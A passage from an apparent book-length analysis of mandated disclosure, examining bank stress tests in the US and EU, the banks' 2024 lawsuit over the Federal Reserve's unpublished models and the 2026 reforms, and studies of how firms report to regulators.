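Under REACH, ECHA publishes much of what firms write in their own dossiers. In a bank stress test, the bank gives its regulator data in confidence, and the regulator publishes its own estimate of what a severe recession would do to the bank. Investors can then sell the bank's shares or refuse to lend to it, so a bad result can harm the bank even if the regulator imposes no penalty. American regulators published such results in May 2009, during a banking crisis, and confidence recovered. European regulators did so in July 2011, and one of the banks that passed needed a rescue that October.

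### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owns and repaid everything it owes. Regulators compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which ordinary loans count in full and safe government bonds count for little or nothing.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, which count in full, and $30 billion of US government bonds, which count for nothing. It owes depositors and other lenders $122 billion. Its capital is therefore $8 billion, and its capital ratio is 8%. The regulator imagines a recession and estimates what the bank would earn and lose each year (in billions of dollars, ignoring taxes, dividends and any change in the loans):

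| Year | Capital at start | Income before loan losses | Loan losses | Capital at end | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.5% |

The bank's lowest capital ratio in the test is 3%. If the pass mark is 4%, the bank is $1 billion short and must raise that much now, before any recession arrives. But if the regulator had assumed losses one-tenth smaller, the lowest ratio would have been 4%, and the bank would have passed. So a bank that dislikes its result can dispute the regulator's assumptions, and a regulator that wants good results can assume a mild recession.

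### The United States, May 2009

By early 2009 investors expected American banks to lose a great deal on mortgages, but they could not tell how much each bank would lose. That February the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and other regulators put the 19 largest banks, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, through the same test at the same time.

Each bank first estimated its own losses for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one matching the usual forecasts and one worse. Regulators suggested a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18% to 20% for credit cards in the worse scenario, but banks with evidence for a different rate could use it. Regulators then demanded detailed data on the loans, compared the banks with one another and settled on their own figures.

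Regulators normally keep the results of bank examinations secret, but in 2009 the Federal Reserve published each bank's projected losses by type of loan, and the capital it lacked, in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. In the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value over two years, more than US commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1920. The test assessed each bank's capital only at the end of 2010, while later American tests also reported the lowest point along the way. By then, a bank needed common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, and at least 6% on a broader measure called Tier 1 capital.

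Ten banks needed more capital, a total of $74.6 billion. Their shortfalls ranged from $0.6 billion at PNC to $33.9 billion at Bank of America. The total would have been $185 billion based on December 2008 balance sheets, but regulators reduced it to account for steps the banks had since taken to strengthen their capital and for good first-quarter results. Citigroup's shortfall fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, mainly because it was exchanging preferred shares for common shares.

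The ten banks had until November to fill their capital gaps, and nine did. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve (2009) counted $39 billion of new equity and $23 billion of converted preferred shares, and sales of businesses and assets made up part of the rest. A year after the test, Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, reported that the 19 tested banks had added more than $200 billion of common equity (Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*).

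### What share prices showed

An event study tests whether an announcement gave investors new information. The researcher estimates how a share usually moves with the market, uses that to predict its return for the days around the announcement, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, did this for four points in the 2009 test, using three-day windows. They left out GMAC, which had no traded shares. The table gives simple averages for the nine banks that turned out to have a shortfall and the nine that did not.

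| Event in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators announce the test, 10 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Officials explain how they will use it, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Regulators publish the method, 24 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Regulators publish the results, 7 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

The weak banks' shares rose sharply in February, more than two months before regulators published the banks' capital gaps, while the strong banks' shares barely moved. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak, but not how weak they were. After adjusting for investors' expectations, Peristiani and colleagues found that the shares of banks with larger gaps did worse when the results came out. The weak banks' shares still rose on average, probably because analysts had expected a larger total gap, of $100 billion to $200 billion.

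Share prices moved most when officials explained what would happen to a bank that did badly. Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks, and the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital. To separate the effects of the two announcements, Peristiani and colleagues looked at credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a bank's default. The Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, whose stakes the new capital might dilute, while both shareholders and lenders had reason to fear nationalisation. The cost of insuring the weak banks' debt fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the strong banks', so relief about nationalisation probably explains part of the rise in share prices.

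Much of the calm that people credit to the published stress test figures came from a public promise about how the government would use them. This finding is relevant to any disclosure rule.

The study has weaknesses. It covers only 18 banks, and it uses a share price movement, the February jump, to measure what investors expected. Its baseline for normal returns is the year to June 2007, before the crisis, when bank shares moved much less. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It measures the size of each bank's abnormal return and ignores the direction, because a 3% rise at one bank and a 3% fall at another average to zero even though investors learned something about both. Around the 2009 results, the average movement was 9.5%. The usual figure in the turbulent months before the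 results was 6.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the calmer months afterwards the usual figure was 2.7%, and the movement around the results was clearly larger than that.

Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks' share prices moved by an average of about 2.75% across all nine announcements from 2009 to 2015, compared with 1.5% in ordinary periods. Trading also rose. Shares of large banks that had not taken the test moved too, especially those whose prices normally track the tested banks, so investors were also learning about the industry. Most of the researchers on the two studies worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the tests, but they used public market data that others can check.

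### Europe, July 2011

In 2011, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that had opened that January, published stress test results for 90 banks. To pass, a bank had to keep core Tier 1 capital, a measure close to common equity, at 5% or more of its risk-weighted assets over two years.

Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed the test, with a total shortfall of €26.8 billion. But the EBA counted capital that banks had raised by the end of April 2011, about €50 billion across the industry. This reduced the failures to eight and the shortfall to €2.5 billion, according to the EBA press release in Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results* (2011). Another 16 banks passed with capital ratios below 6%.

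Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed the stress test with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice what it needed. By October 2011 it could no longer fund itself. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew as they grew more worried about the government bonds it held. The test measured whether a bank's capital could absorb losses, not whether lenders would keep lending. Dexia's collapse therefore did not strictly contradict its result, though few people outside banking would have drawn that distinction at the time.

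However, Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, found that share prices responded to the results in July and that the market could not have predicted them. The EBA had published some 3,400 data points for each bank, and investors paid attention to measures of how vulnerable each bank looked in the simulated downturn, including some related to liquidity, the problem that later brought down Dexia. A bank's holdings of government debt seemed to matter when considered alone, but not once Petrella and Resti allowed for its other characteristics.

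So the European test informed investors but failed to reassure them. An investor can distrust a pass mark and still use the data behind it.

### Why one publication calmed markets

| | United States, 2009 | European Union, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the published results | 19 | 90 |
| Shortfall on year-end balance sheets | $185 billion | €26.8 billion |
| Shortfall after later capital measures | $74.6 billion at 10 banks | €2.5 billion at 8 banks |
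| Figures per bank | about two dozen in the main table | about 3,400 |
| Who would supply capital | US Treasury | no common EU source |

Severity is the most obvious difference. American regulators failed more than half of the banks and assumed loan losses worse than those of the Depression. The recession they assumed was less extreme, and unemployment in 2009 turned out higher than the 8.9% in their worse scenario. But by the end of that year, halfway through the period the test covered, loan losses had reached only about 40% of the estimate, according to Bernanke.

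The EBA's scenario did not include a government default, the event that investors feared most. Critics told SBS that it should have allowed for one, most likely by Greece. The EBA did make banks take some losses on government debt, and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) records that Greek banks suffered most from this. But these losses depended on credit ratings and were much smaller than a default would cause. In early 2012 Greece's private creditors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

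European regulators published far more detail than American ones, so greater detail cannot explain why the American tests were more successful. The extra detail may even have weakened confidence in the European headline result, since anyone who thought the scenario too mild could use a bank's published holdings of Greek bonds to do a harsher calculation. That ability benefited investors. However, *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which compares American and European tests from 2009 to 2019, finds that uncertainty about banks, measured by disagreement among rating agencies, fell after American results. It fell most for large, highly indebted banks that had failed. The paper suggests that the way the European programme disclosed its results may explain why its effect was different.

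A public source of capital probably mattered at least as much as the severity of the test. In 2009 any bank that could not raise money from investors could get it from the Treasury, so a bank with a large published capital shortfall could issue new shares on known terms instead of collapsing. A Federal Reserve official who worked on the test told the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022) that nobody at the Fed knew whether it would inspire confidence, and credited the Treasury's promise with supporting its credibility. The official also thought that deciding on a good result in advance would have destroyed that credibility.

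The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2011) had no money of its own to offer banks that failed its stress test. It recommended that national supervisors ask those banks to submit a plan by 15 October for returning to a 5% capital ratio. Any public money would have to come from national governments, and investors were worried about the Greek government's own debts. A regulator in that position has a reason to avoid a harsh test, because publishing a large capital shortfall that nobody can fill might start a run. It is hard to know whether this influenced the EBA's scenario.

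Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and economic conditions also differed. American share prices had begun to recover in March 2009, two months before the stress test results, whereas the European debt crisis worsened after July 2011.

### Raising capital for the test date

A stress test starts from the balance sheet on a particular date, so a bank can improve its result by looking stronger on that date than it usually does. Bankers call this form of gaming window dressing.

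Suppose the bank in the worked example sells $15 billion of its loans just before the test. Its risk-weighted assets fall to $85 billion, and its projected losses and income shrink in proportion. Its capital still starts at $8 billion but now falls only to $3.75 billion, so its lowest ratio is 3.75 ÷ 85, or 4.4%, and it passes. If it buys the loans back a month later, it is again $1 billion short, but its published result still shows a pass. Polluters do much the same when they cut emissions on the days when air monitors run.

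American banks seem to have raised their capital temporarily for stress tests. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compares banks that took the tests with banks that did not. Tested banks raised their capital ratios more in the test's starting quarter, and the increase reversed afterwards. They also cut dividends more.

There is a more innocent explanation for part of the reversal. From 2011 large American banks also had to submit their plans for dividends and share buybacks, and the Federal Reserve used the stress test in deciding whether to object. A bank that saved capital before the test and paid it out after approval was following the procedure. Tested banks are also much larger than the others, so the two groups might follow different seasonal patterns even without the tests. Even so, if the ratio is regularly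 higher on the test date than a few months later, the published result shows investors the bank when its ratio is temporarily high.

Banks in Europe also timed capital increases to the test. The chairman of the European Banking Authority (EBA) described a cluster of board meetings in the days before the cut-off of 30 April 2011, at which banks decided to raise capital. The EBA had set the cut-off partly to encourage this. Issuing new shares makes a bank better able to absorb losses, so a bank that did so to pass the test was doing what the regulator wanted, unless it later reversed the increase.

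A bank could also shift its lending toward loans for which the regulator's models predict smaller losses. Flannery and colleagues tested for this by comparing the Federal Reserve's loss estimates with the banks' own. If banks were adapting to the test, they should have lent less in categories where the Federal Reserve's estimates were higher than theirs. The gap between the estimates predicted loan growth significantly in only two of the seven loan types, and in one of those, lending grew faster where the Federal Reserve was more pessimistic. But the study covered only broad categories, so it would have missed a bank that swapped one kind of mortgage for another.

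### Did the results become predictable?

Banks can game a stress test more easily if they know what to expect. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared successive American tests and found that banks' projected losses in 2014 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2013. They did not find this surprising, since a bank's loans and the Federal Reserve's scenarios change little in a year. But if anyone can predict this year's result from last year's, investors learn little from its publication, and banks have time to prepare.

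Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks' shares moved more than usual at all six stress test announcements from 2013 to 2015, and that the difference was statistically significant at four. The movements were much smaller than in 2009 but did not shrink over those three years.

Both findings can be true because Glasserman and Tangirala studied projected losses, while investors also care about whether the Federal Reserve will let a bank pay dividends. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* that investors value the announcements both for news about future payouts and for signals of a bank's resilience. From 2013 to 2015, the Federal Reserve published the projected losses about a week before its payout decisions, and shares moved more on the first date each year. Investors could probably guess many of the payout decisions from the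 losses, so this timing does not show which kind of news they were reacting to.

Flannery and colleagues caution that, apart from 2009, nearly all the announcements came in good years for banks, when few failed. The 2009 test, the last published in a real crisis with many banks in doubt, had the Treasury's backing.

### Investors' trust and supervisors' trust

Share prices and the cost of default insurance show whether investors trust a bank, but not whether the bank and its supervisors trust each other. These two kinds of trust could easily move in opposite directions. For example, harsh public treatment by officials might restore investors' confidence in a bank and also make the bank resent the officials.

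Bernanke described supervisors' traditional view that confidentiality makes banks more willing to cooperate. The 2009 stress-testing exercise was not a fair test of that view, because the banks were in no position to resist supervisors. The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks, and some of them expected to need more government capital.

In Europe, where the EBA had less power over the banks, one of about 90 did refuse. Helaba, a German bank owned largely by public bodies, pulled out just before publication in a dispute over which of its capital should count. Such disputes over a regulator's calculations become likely once it publishes its own estimate of a firm's condition.

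From 2014 the Federal Reserve let a bank reduce its planned dividends once before the decision if they would take it below the minimum capital ratio, although the published results showed the bank's lowest ratios under both the original and the reduced plan. Schneider, Strahan and Yang, in *Bank Stress Testing*, found that the large trading banks faced tougher tests than other banks, which is evidence that they had not captured their regulator. It is little evidence of whether they thought the tests were fair. Bankers complained in particular that the Federal Reserve kept the full details of its models secret, so they could not work out why its estimates differed from their own.

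## The banks' lawsuit over the Federal Reserve's unpublished models

The bankers' complaints about secret models became more serious in 2020, when the Federal Reserve began using each bank's test result to set how much capital it must hold. Banks still had to give supervisors detailed loan data but could not reproduce the calculation that turned the data into a requirement. Their trade associations sued in December 2024. By the end of 2026 the Federal Reserve had agreed to publish its models, and the associations had decided to drop the case.

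### From a test result to a capital requirement

A rule of March 2020 created the stress capital buffer, which each bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. Common equity has to be at least 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The buffer is then

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the test + a year's planned dividends

with each term a percentage of risk-weighted assets. It cannot be less than 2.5%, and the biggest banks owe a further surcharge.

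Suppose the bank in the earlier example, whose ratio fell from 8% to 3%, has only common equity as capital and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 5.5% on top of the 4.5% minimum, so it needs a ratio of 10%. It has only 8%, so the rules automatically restrict its dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. If the Federal Reserve's model had assumed loan losses one-tenth smaller, the requirement would have been 9%, or $1 billion less capital for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

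Requirements could change a lot from year to year. After the 2024 test, they rose for more than half of the banks, and by at least 0.7 percentage points for about a third of the banks, according to the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks.

The Federal Reserve published its recession scenario each year without inviting comments on it, and disclosed its models only in part. Under changes it announced in February 2019, banks could see descriptions of the models with some of the equations, ranges of loss rates for different kinds of loan, and the losses the models predicted for made-up portfolios (Federal Reserve, 2019). A bank could compare its own loans with these portfolios but could not run those loans through the models, so it could hardly check the Federal Reserve's figures, even though the Federal Reserve could check the bank's.

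### The complaint

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio. Their main claim was that the Federal Reserve had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before the rule binds anyone. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), the scenarios and models have the force of law because they determine how much capital a bank must hold, so the Federal Reserve should have proposed them like any other rule.

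The associations also argued that the government may not judge anyone by standards it keeps secret, and that the Federal Reserve had dismissed requests for transparency. When banks asked for the models during the 2020 rulemaking, the Federal Reserve replied that its methodology "was not part of the proposal".

The banking associations made limited demands. They supported stress tests and the buffer, and asked the court to require public comment from the 2026 test onward. None of their claims concerned the data that banks have to hand over. They sued the day after the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the tests. They welcomed the announcement, but said that the deadline for challenging some of the 2019 policies was February 2025 and that they could not be sure the reform would come in time. They promised to work with the Federal Reserve on the reform, which fits the pattern Coglianese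 found at the EPA.

Besides procedure, the associations objected to the cost of the tests, which they put at billions of dollars a year for individual companies. Banks with low requirements under the unpublished models would have had much less reason to sue.

### The case for a secret model

The Federal Reserve defended its secrecy in *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), arguing that banks could use the full models to change their test results without changing their risks.

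Suppose there are two kinds of loan, A and B, and each would lose 8% in a severe recession. The Fed's model, like any model, makes errors, and it predicts 5% for A and 11% for B. A bank that knows this moves $10 billion from B to A. Its projected losses fall by $600 million and its required capital buffer shrinks, but it is as risky as before. It might become riskier if it chooses the A loans that pay the most interest and the model predicts the same losses for them as for safer ones. If every bank knows the model, many may move into A and get into trouble together.

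Secrecy prevents much of this, but a bank that does not know the model may turn down socially beneficial loans because it fears that the test will assign them high losses. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (2023) analysed this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In the example, if a loan is worth making only when the model's loss rate is 9% or lower, a bank that has seen the model lends to A, while a bank that knows only that the rate could be 5% or 11% may lend to neither.

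Leitner and Williams concluded that secrecy deters gaming but can still be worse than disclosure. They found that a regulator that can choose the pass mark does better to reveal its model if it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. Their model is theoretical and does not estimate how much lending American banks gave up, but the associations claimed that the unpredictable requirements made banks hold excess capital and lend less, including to small businesses.

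The associations rejected the concern that banks would game published models. They argued that supervisors could spot a bank that did so and deal with it, and that a bank that adjusts its business to meet a published standard is only obeying the law. They also argued that if a bank can improve its result without reducing its risk, the model is faulty and outside experts could help fix it.

The point about obeying the law rests on the assumption that the standard measures risk well, which is what is in doubt. The point about repair is much better, but it depends on who sends in the comments. Banks know more than anyone about their own loans, and they have every reason to report that the model overstates the losses on B but no reason to report that it understates the losses on A. If the Federal Reserve fixes only the errors reported to it, the corrected model will predict losses that are too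 low on average, even if every comment is true.

### The pause and the 2025 proposals

In March 2025 the associations asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. According to American Banker's *Banks move for speedy end to Fed stress test lawsuit*, they wanted a ruling by 31 October, in time to change the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve filed its own motion asking the judge to rule in its favor, defending its procedure in court while preparing to change it.

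In May the two sides filed a *Joint Motion To Stay Proceedings*, asking the court to pause the case until 1 August, and the court agreed. It later extended the pause to 15 October, and on 1 October the parties asked for another extension, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The pause committed neither side to anything, but it let the Federal Reserve avoid a possible defeat and left the associations free to revive the case if the reform disappointed them.

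Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, immediately objected in *Federal Reserve Joins Banking Industry in Pausing Stress Test Lawsuit* (2025) that publishing the models would make the tests weaker and easier to game, and that the results would give a false sense of security.

The Federal Reserve issued its two proposals on 24 October 2025. One set out the scenarios for the 2026 test. The other, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), opened the models to comment. The Federal Reserve would publish full documentation of its models each year and invite comment on the scenarios and on any material change to a model before using it. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the test would start from banks' balance sheets on 30 September instead of 31 December to make time for the comments.

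Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, supported the proposals but criticized the institution for acting "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Her statement supports the associations' account of why the Federal Reserve moved, but the change of vice chair matters too. Michael Barr, who opposed the proposals, held the post until February 2025. Bowman, who thought the reform overdue, took over that June.

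### Frozen buffers

On 4 February 2026 the board finalized the 2026 scenarios, which the Federal Reserve (2026) described as substantially similar to those it had proposed. The board also voted to keep every bank's buffer at its current level until 2027, when it could calculate new buffers using models that had been through public comment.

Barr, still a member of the board, dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he wrote that he had opposed public comment on the models because it would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze was an example of this. The Federal Reserve would run a 2026 test using the banks' latest risks, then ignore the results when setting their requirements.

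The 2026 results came out in June, and all 32 banks passed. *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks* (Sweet, 2026) reports that in a scenario with 10% unemployment and a 58% fall in share prices, the banks would lose $708 billion on loans and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. That was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

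The freeze probably did not lower requirements overall, since new buffers based on such mild results would probably have been smaller on average. But a bank whose risks had grown since the previous test avoided an increase, and Barr's objection was about such banks.

Barr's broader worry has a precedent. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen 2015) studies an earlier test that set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two huge American mortgage companies. Their regulator wrote the model into a public regulation and left its equations and parameters unchanged while the rule was in force. When house prices collapsed, the model badly underpredicted mortgage losses, and in 2008 the government had to take over both companies. But the rule did not require the regulator to leave the model unchanged, and a yearly schedule for comments should make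 revisions more routine. The danger is greatest in a fast-moving crisis, when supervisors may need to change a model within weeks.

### The final rules

The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. They closely follow the 2025 proposals. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the main requirements:

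- Each year the Federal Reserve must seek comment on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
- From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two latest test results. The delay ensures that both results come from models that went through public comment.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market crashes each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

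The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on a new model of banks' non-interest income. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level.

Averaging two years explains how the swings could halve. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one test, 5 in the next and 3 in the one after that. Under the old method its buffer jumps up by 2 points and back down again. With averaging, the two later buffers both rest on a 4-point fall, so nothing changes. In general, if R is a bank's test result in a given year, then

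change in average = (R this year − R two years ago) ÷ 2

The yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between results two years apart. If results vary randomly, that difference is typically as large as the difference between results one year apart, so averaging halves the swings. Averaging does not slow a steady trend. If a bank's result worsens by one point every year, its buffer still rises by one point every year, but half a year later than it would without averaging.

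Averaging does not reduce the gain from gaming either. A bank that makes one year's result look a point better lowers its requirement by half a point for two years, instead of a full point for one.

Bowman said the reforms would make the tests transparent and more sensitive to risk, and would assure the public that capital requirements properly reflect the risks banks take. She had said earlier that two provisions came from public comments (Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). Barr warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, argued that the Federal Reserve should stop using an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital requirements. He said supervisors should instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks'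 assumptions.

The associations got most of what they had sued for. The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and others have decided to withdraw the suit, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported on 5 December 2026 in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*. They said this was because the Federal Reserve now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, invites comments and averages the results. No court will therefore decide in this case whether a stress test model is a rule that needs public comment. To return to secrecy, a later board would first have to repeal the 2026 rules through public comment, and the banks could sue again.

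### What caused the conflict

This dispute is poor evidence that mandated disclosure makes firms hostile to regulators. The banks had been filing confidential reports for years, and the lawsuit was over information that the Federal Reserve kept from them. They sued only after the secret models had started to cost them money directly, so it is hard to say how much of their anger was about secrecy and how much about capital.

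The lawsuit suggests that a regulator that uses firms' reports to impose a cost on them should expect the firms to demand to see the calculation. At Resende, Brazil and the IAEA could both accept secrecy because the inspectors found another way to check the material. The Federal Reserve's sample portfolios were a similar compromise, but they did not satisfy the banks or, eventually, the board.

The Federal Reserve's peace with the banks has also strained its relations with others. On 10 September 2026 Better Markets sued the Fed over a separate set of capital rules, alleging that Bowman had coached bankers in "secret meetings" on how to comment on them (Campbell, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process*). The allegation is unproven. But public comment builds trust only if the public believes the regulator treats every commenter alike, and Ayres and Braithwaite warned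 that close cooperation can turn into capture.

### How to tell whether banks game the published models

The banks' gain in predictability may come with more gaming of the stress tests, but it is too early to know how much. The next few tests should provide evidence if researchers make the right comparisons.

Banks' lending is the most direct evidence of whether they game the model. Flannery and colleagues looked for shifts in lending across only seven broad types of loan, at a time when banks had to guess at the models. Now that the equations are public, researchers can calculate the predicted loss for much narrower groups of loans. If tested banks lend more in the groups where the model predicts smaller losses than the banks themselves do, and similar untested banks don't, the tested banks are probably gaming the model. The Federal Reserve would have to do much of this work itself or share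 data with researchers, because banks report individual loans only to supervisors.

The new starting date will help show whether banks window-dress for the stress tests. If the tests caused the temporary rise in capital ratios that Cornett and colleagues found, the rise should move from the end of December to the end of September. If it stays in December, something else in the banks' yearly cycle probably explains it. The earlier date also prevents banks from adjusting the tested balance sheets to suit the draft scenarios, if the Federal Reserve publishes those in October as it did in 2025. But the models hardly change from year to year, so banks can prepare for them at any time.

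The Federal Reserve could publish how each change it makes after public comment affects projected losses, so that readers can see whether the changes mostly go in one direction. The associations have already proposed that the model of non-interest income tie costs such as credit card rewards more closely to the income they help to earn. This is sensible, since people who spend less in a recession also collect fewer rewards. It would probably also reduce projected losses. One such change means little, but if nearly all the changes over five years reduce projected losses, the process is correcting the errors that hurt banks and leaving those that help them.

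A smaller fall in capital ratios would be much harder to interpret. If the combined ratio falls by only 1.2 points in the next test, compared with 1.6 in 2026, the banks may have become safer, the scenario milder or the model more lenient, or the banks may have learned to game the test. Even 2026 is an imperfect baseline, because the Federal Reserve changed some of its models for that test and had published them for comment before the balance-sheet date. The 2.5% floor on the buffer also limits what banks can gain from gaming the test. A bank whose ratio falls by 1.6 points and that plans dividends worth 0.7 points gets a result of 2.3%, which is already below the floor, so it gains nothing by gaming the test further. With results this mild, banks whose buffers are well above the floor have the most to gain.

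The Federal Reserve could separate these explanations by running a second, unpublished model on the same data every year, much as satellites provided an independent check on China's air monitors. If projected losses fell in the published model but not in the unpublished one, banks would probably be exploiting the published model's errors. The associations' main legal claim was that the models set binding requirements, so it would not obviously apply if the second model set none. But banks might object again if supervisors began acting on the second model's results.

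## Studies that measure how firms report when regulators are lenient or strict

Researchers can study whether banks game the published stress test models by comparing tested banks with similar untested ones. To learn whether a duty to disclose makes firms more cooperative or more hostile, they would need to compare firms that have the duty with similar firms that don't, and the nuclear, chemical and banking cases do not allow this. Every state that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons must report to the IAEA, and states that stayed out often did so because they wanted nuclear weapons. Every firm that sells enough of a chemical in the EU must register it. Small American banks are exempt from the stress tests, but they differ from the largest banks in many other ways and still report to supervisors.

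Comparing the same firms before and after the disclosure duty began does not help much either. Chemical firms seldom appeal ECHA's decisions, but there were no such decisions to appeal before REACH. Other events also complicate the comparison, such as a war in Iran's case and a financial crisis in the banks' case.

Researchers have come closer by studying what happens after changes in the regulator's tone, the reward for confessing, the audience for the information or the size of the fines. Only the study of tone randomly assigned firms to different treatments.

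### A friendly letter from the regulator

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises about 7,000 firms that sell or advise on products such as mortgages and insurance. Each year they must complete a long online questionnaire about their staff, customers and sales. For most of them, the questionnaire is the main or only contact with the AFM. In 2017 the AFM let researchers change the letters that told firms to fill it in. *The Tone from Above* (Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

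Some firms, chosen at random, received supportive letters that explained why the AFM wanted the information and offered help. Others received strict, formal letters that gave no reasons. Both groups had the same duty to report and could get the same help if they asked.

The researchers measured how many questions a firm answered, because a firm can avoid follow-up questions by choosing its answers carefully. They also recorded whether it answered an optional question about what set it apart from competitors, and how precise its figures were:

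precision = 1 − (zeros at the end of the number ÷ digits in the number)

A firm that reports sales of €184,300 scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, while one that reports €184,327 scores 1.

They predicted that the supportive letters would improve reporting. They also submitted their hypotheses and planned analysis to the journal before collecting the data, which made it hard to drop the prediction later. It failed:

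| | Supportive letters | Strict letters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 111 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| Average precision | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Answered the optional question | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Missed the deadline | 13.9% | 12.3% |
| Hours spent, by the firm's own estimate | 3.87 | 3.86 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With almost 2,300 firms in each group, the experiment would probably have detected even a small average benefit.

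The researchers also predicted that the supportive letters would work better on firms with a long-term outlook, which they measured by whether a firm expected its sales and staff to grow. The results fit this prediction somewhat better. Among firms that did not expect to grow, the supportive letters lowered a combined score for reporting quality by about 7% of a standard deviation, a borderline statistically significant result. Among firms that did expect to grow, the letters made almost no difference to the score.

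Van Duin and colleagues suggest that firms with a short-term outlook took the friendly tone as a sign of weak enforcement. In the simple model of when firms report (C < p × F), a friendly letter may lower a firm's estimate of p, the chance of being caught. Suppose a broker would spend €300 in staff time to look up exact figures, and expects to lose €4,000 if the AFM catches it guessing. If the broker thinks the chance of being caught is 10%, guessing costs €400 on average, so it looks up the figures. If the letter lowers its estimate to 5%, guessing costs only €200 on average, so it guesses.

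This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not ask firms how likely they thought they were to be caught. They did ask whether the AFM had informed the firms clearly and in good time, and the two groups gave similar answers. The letters may have changed few minds. A 2012 survey the researchers cite found that these firms were critical of the AFM's supervision and doubted that it needed the data. A friendly letter is also easy for a regulator to send, so a suspicious firm has little reason to believe it.

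Firms that filled in the questionnaire for the first time reported better than those with experience, although the theory of responsive regulation predicts that cooperation will grow as firms and regulators keep meeting. But the sample included only about 70 newcomers, and they may have been more anxious to please.

About 64% of firms in the experiment also got a standard reminder, which may have weakened the effect of the original letters. Around 30 received a letter printed on stationery from the brewer Heineken, but excluding them barely changed the results. A more serious limit is that nobody checked whether the answers were true. The AFM also told firms that they could estimate most of the figures, so firms could round their numbers without breaking a rule. The experiment therefore measured effort and provides little evidence of whether a firm would admit to something that could get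 it fined.

### Confessing in return for leniency

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for firms that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and normally correct them within 60. The EPA also loosely assures these firms that it will not refer their cases for criminal prosecution. From 1997 to 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities confessed to violations. Because they did so voluntarily, the policy is better evidence on leniency than on mandates, although many facilities confessed to not having filed a mandatory report.

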